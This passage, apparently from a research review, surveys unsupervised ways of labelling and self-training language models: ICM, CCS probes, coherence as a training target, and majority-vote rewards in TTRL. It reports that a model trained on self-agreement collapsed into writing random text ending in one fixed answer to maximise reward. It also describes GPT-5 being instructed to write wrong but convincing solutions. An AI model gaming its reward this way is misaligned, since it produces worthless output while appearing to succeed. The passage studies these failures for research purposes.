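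Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Their own methods had limits too. When they increased the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Larger sets of correct labels probably teach a model something new, which its own labels cannot do.

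### When another pattern fits better than the truth

The maths and misconception tasks suit these methods because correctness is the most obvious way to divide the claims. Canavan and colleagues built tasks where correctness is not the most obvious division. They tested probes such as CCS, and the less compute-intensive method of reusing a model's own labels as examples. They did not test ICM.

In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra exclamation marks in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is a more prominent feature to the model, so the methods are more likely to detect it.

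The failure was clearer on political statements. The prompt was to judge whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Such labels can be perfectly consistent with one another while tracking a different property from the one specified in the prompt.

Unbalanced training data caused problems in some cases. The researchers had models separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, using training sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No method that learned from those sets scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on simple statements with known answers reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. On maths solutions, by contrast, CCS did at least as well when every training example was wrong as when half were.

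The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. A good method should give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and leave the opinions in the middle, so that most of the variation in scores comes from the maths. If a method treats both alike, the maths accounts for 50% of the variation. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the maths, because they also gave the opinions confident labels.

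These failures would be hard to notice in practice, because people would use such methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

### Why coherence could help at all

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when a coherent set of answers should be more accurate. They define the coherence of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as

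$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole set. Their example is a person's choice of sauce for burgers and for fries, with these probabilities for each combination:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
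| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For burgers alone, mustard has a probability of 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3. For fries alone, ketchup is also more probable than mayonnaise. A model that answers each question separately could therefore give mustard and ketchup, a pair with a probability of 0.175. The most coherent pair is mayonnaise for both, with a probability of 0.3.

Which pair is better depends on the goal. If the probabilities are accurate, the mayonnaise pair is more likely to be entirely right, but the mustard and ketchup pair has more correct answers on average (0.7 out of two, compared with 0.6). Choosing the most coherent set can therefore reduce the expected number of correct answers.

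Unlike Qiu and colleagues' measure, ICM scores each answer by how well all the others predict it, so answers can support each other in a circle. In the table, anyone who has mayonnaise on one food has it on both, so each answer predicts the other with certainty and the pair gets a perfect score for mutual predictability. The pair would get the same score even if only one person in a hundred liked mayonnaise. Qiu and colleagues' measure would fall, because it also counts how probable the first answer was.

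Their argument for accuracy treats coherence as simplicity. A set of answers with a coherence of −10 takes about 10 bits to describe, given what the model already expects. Suppose we know the correct answers to $N$ randomly chosen questions. With probability $1 - \delta$, the accuracy of any set on those questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

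With 1,000 known answers and $\delta$ = 0.05, this comes to 11 percentage points for a set that takes 10 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100. A simple set that fits the known answers is therefore less likely than a complex one to fit them by luck.

Without known answers, the bound gives no information about accuracy, so coherence alone does not guarantee it. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies the missing evidence, because a false but coherent set of claims will usually conflict with what the model learned from its training text. This should work when the model's expectations are close to the truth, but it gives little protection against a misconception that the training text repeats in many consistent forms. The researchers prove only a worst-case guarantee and conjecture that optimising coherence alone can replace training on known answers.

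The experiments are small. In one, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so later revisions may have reduced accuracy, although picking the best round afterwards also inflates that average.

In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, some honestly and some under instructions to be wrong but convincing. A very small model then scored them, and it rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it scored each one separately. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers instead measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another. It is unclear whether this second measure would also expose mistakes that a model makes without instructions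 to deceive.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also turn agreement into a training reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have a model answer each question 64 times and treat the most common answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that match it:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ gives the most common answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

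Like self-consistency decoding, this reward compares only answers to the same question. But training on it also changes the model, so the next vote comes from the changed version. Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions without the correct answers. Each cell gives the accuracy of a single sample before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
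| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 35.6%, 68.1% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 23.3%, 32.3% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9%, 46.7% | 57.8%, 69.1% | 82.3%, 89.3% | 48.1%, 53.0% |

The trained models did more than learn to give the answer that had originally won the vote. On the AMC problems, a single sample from a small Qwen model after training was more than 20 points more accurate than a vote among 16 samples before training.

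Surprisingly, this works on AIME, where the most common answer was initially right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were nevertheless correct. Suppose ten samples contain one correct answer, three copies of the same wrong answer and six other wrong answers that all differ. The program takes the repeated wrong answer as correct. It still gives the six other wrong answers a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are right.

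That figure overstates the quality of the training signal. On this problem, every response that gets a reward of 1 is wrong and the only correct response gets 0, so training would push the model towards the repeated mistake. The gains must come from problems where the majority is right, or from more general changes that help on many problems.

Some of those changes may have little to do with mathematical knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest MATH-500 problems while its responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620, so it may have learned to stop rambling and state an answer. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that Qwen models improve on such benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, while Llama models do not. The Llama result is therefore more convincing, though its average gain was smaller, at 8 points compared with 24 for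 Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Collapse into one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used nearly the same reward but trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer and on larger sets of problems. At its peak, accuracy on separate test problems was roughly double what it had been before training. On two of the three training sets, this peak matched the one reached by training on correct answers.

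On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. All its samples then agreed, which earned the maximum reward. The reward didn't depend on whether the answer was correct, and repeating one answer is easier to learn than solving the problems.

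When the researchers trained on only the 30 AIME 2024 problems, accuracy did not collapse. For nearly every problem, the model's samples came to agree on one answer, so they all received the same reward and training had almost nothing left to change. With a large supply of new problems, however, training keeps pushing the model towards agreement, which it can reach by giving the same answer to every problem.

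Three changes delayed or prevented the collapse. The researchers could stop training at the right time by checking accuracy on a few problems with known answers. They could keep the original model's majority answers fixed, which worked about as well as updating them and was more stable. They could also train on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without correct answers by looking for the most agreement.

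A model can also lose the correct answer to a single problem without collapsing altogether. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse a simplified version of this training. If the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, an answer with probability $p_i$ does better or worse than average by

$$p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$$

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4, and the correct answer and another wrong one have 0.3 each. The average of these probabilities, each weighted by itself, is 0.34, so the leading answer is 0.06 above average and the other two are 0.04 below. Training raises the leading answer's probability, which increases its advantage in the next round. Hwang and Hwang prove that without enough exploration, meaning some pressure to keep answers varied, training in this model almost always settles on whichever answer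 was ahead at the start.

Exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it can only keep the correct answer among the samples, not move it ahead of the others. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers while training a small Qwen model on MATH-500, at least one of 32 samples was correct more often, but a single sample was correct less often. Turning that variety into accuracy requires a way to identify the right answer other than the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking the responses with external tools before the vote decides the reward, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.
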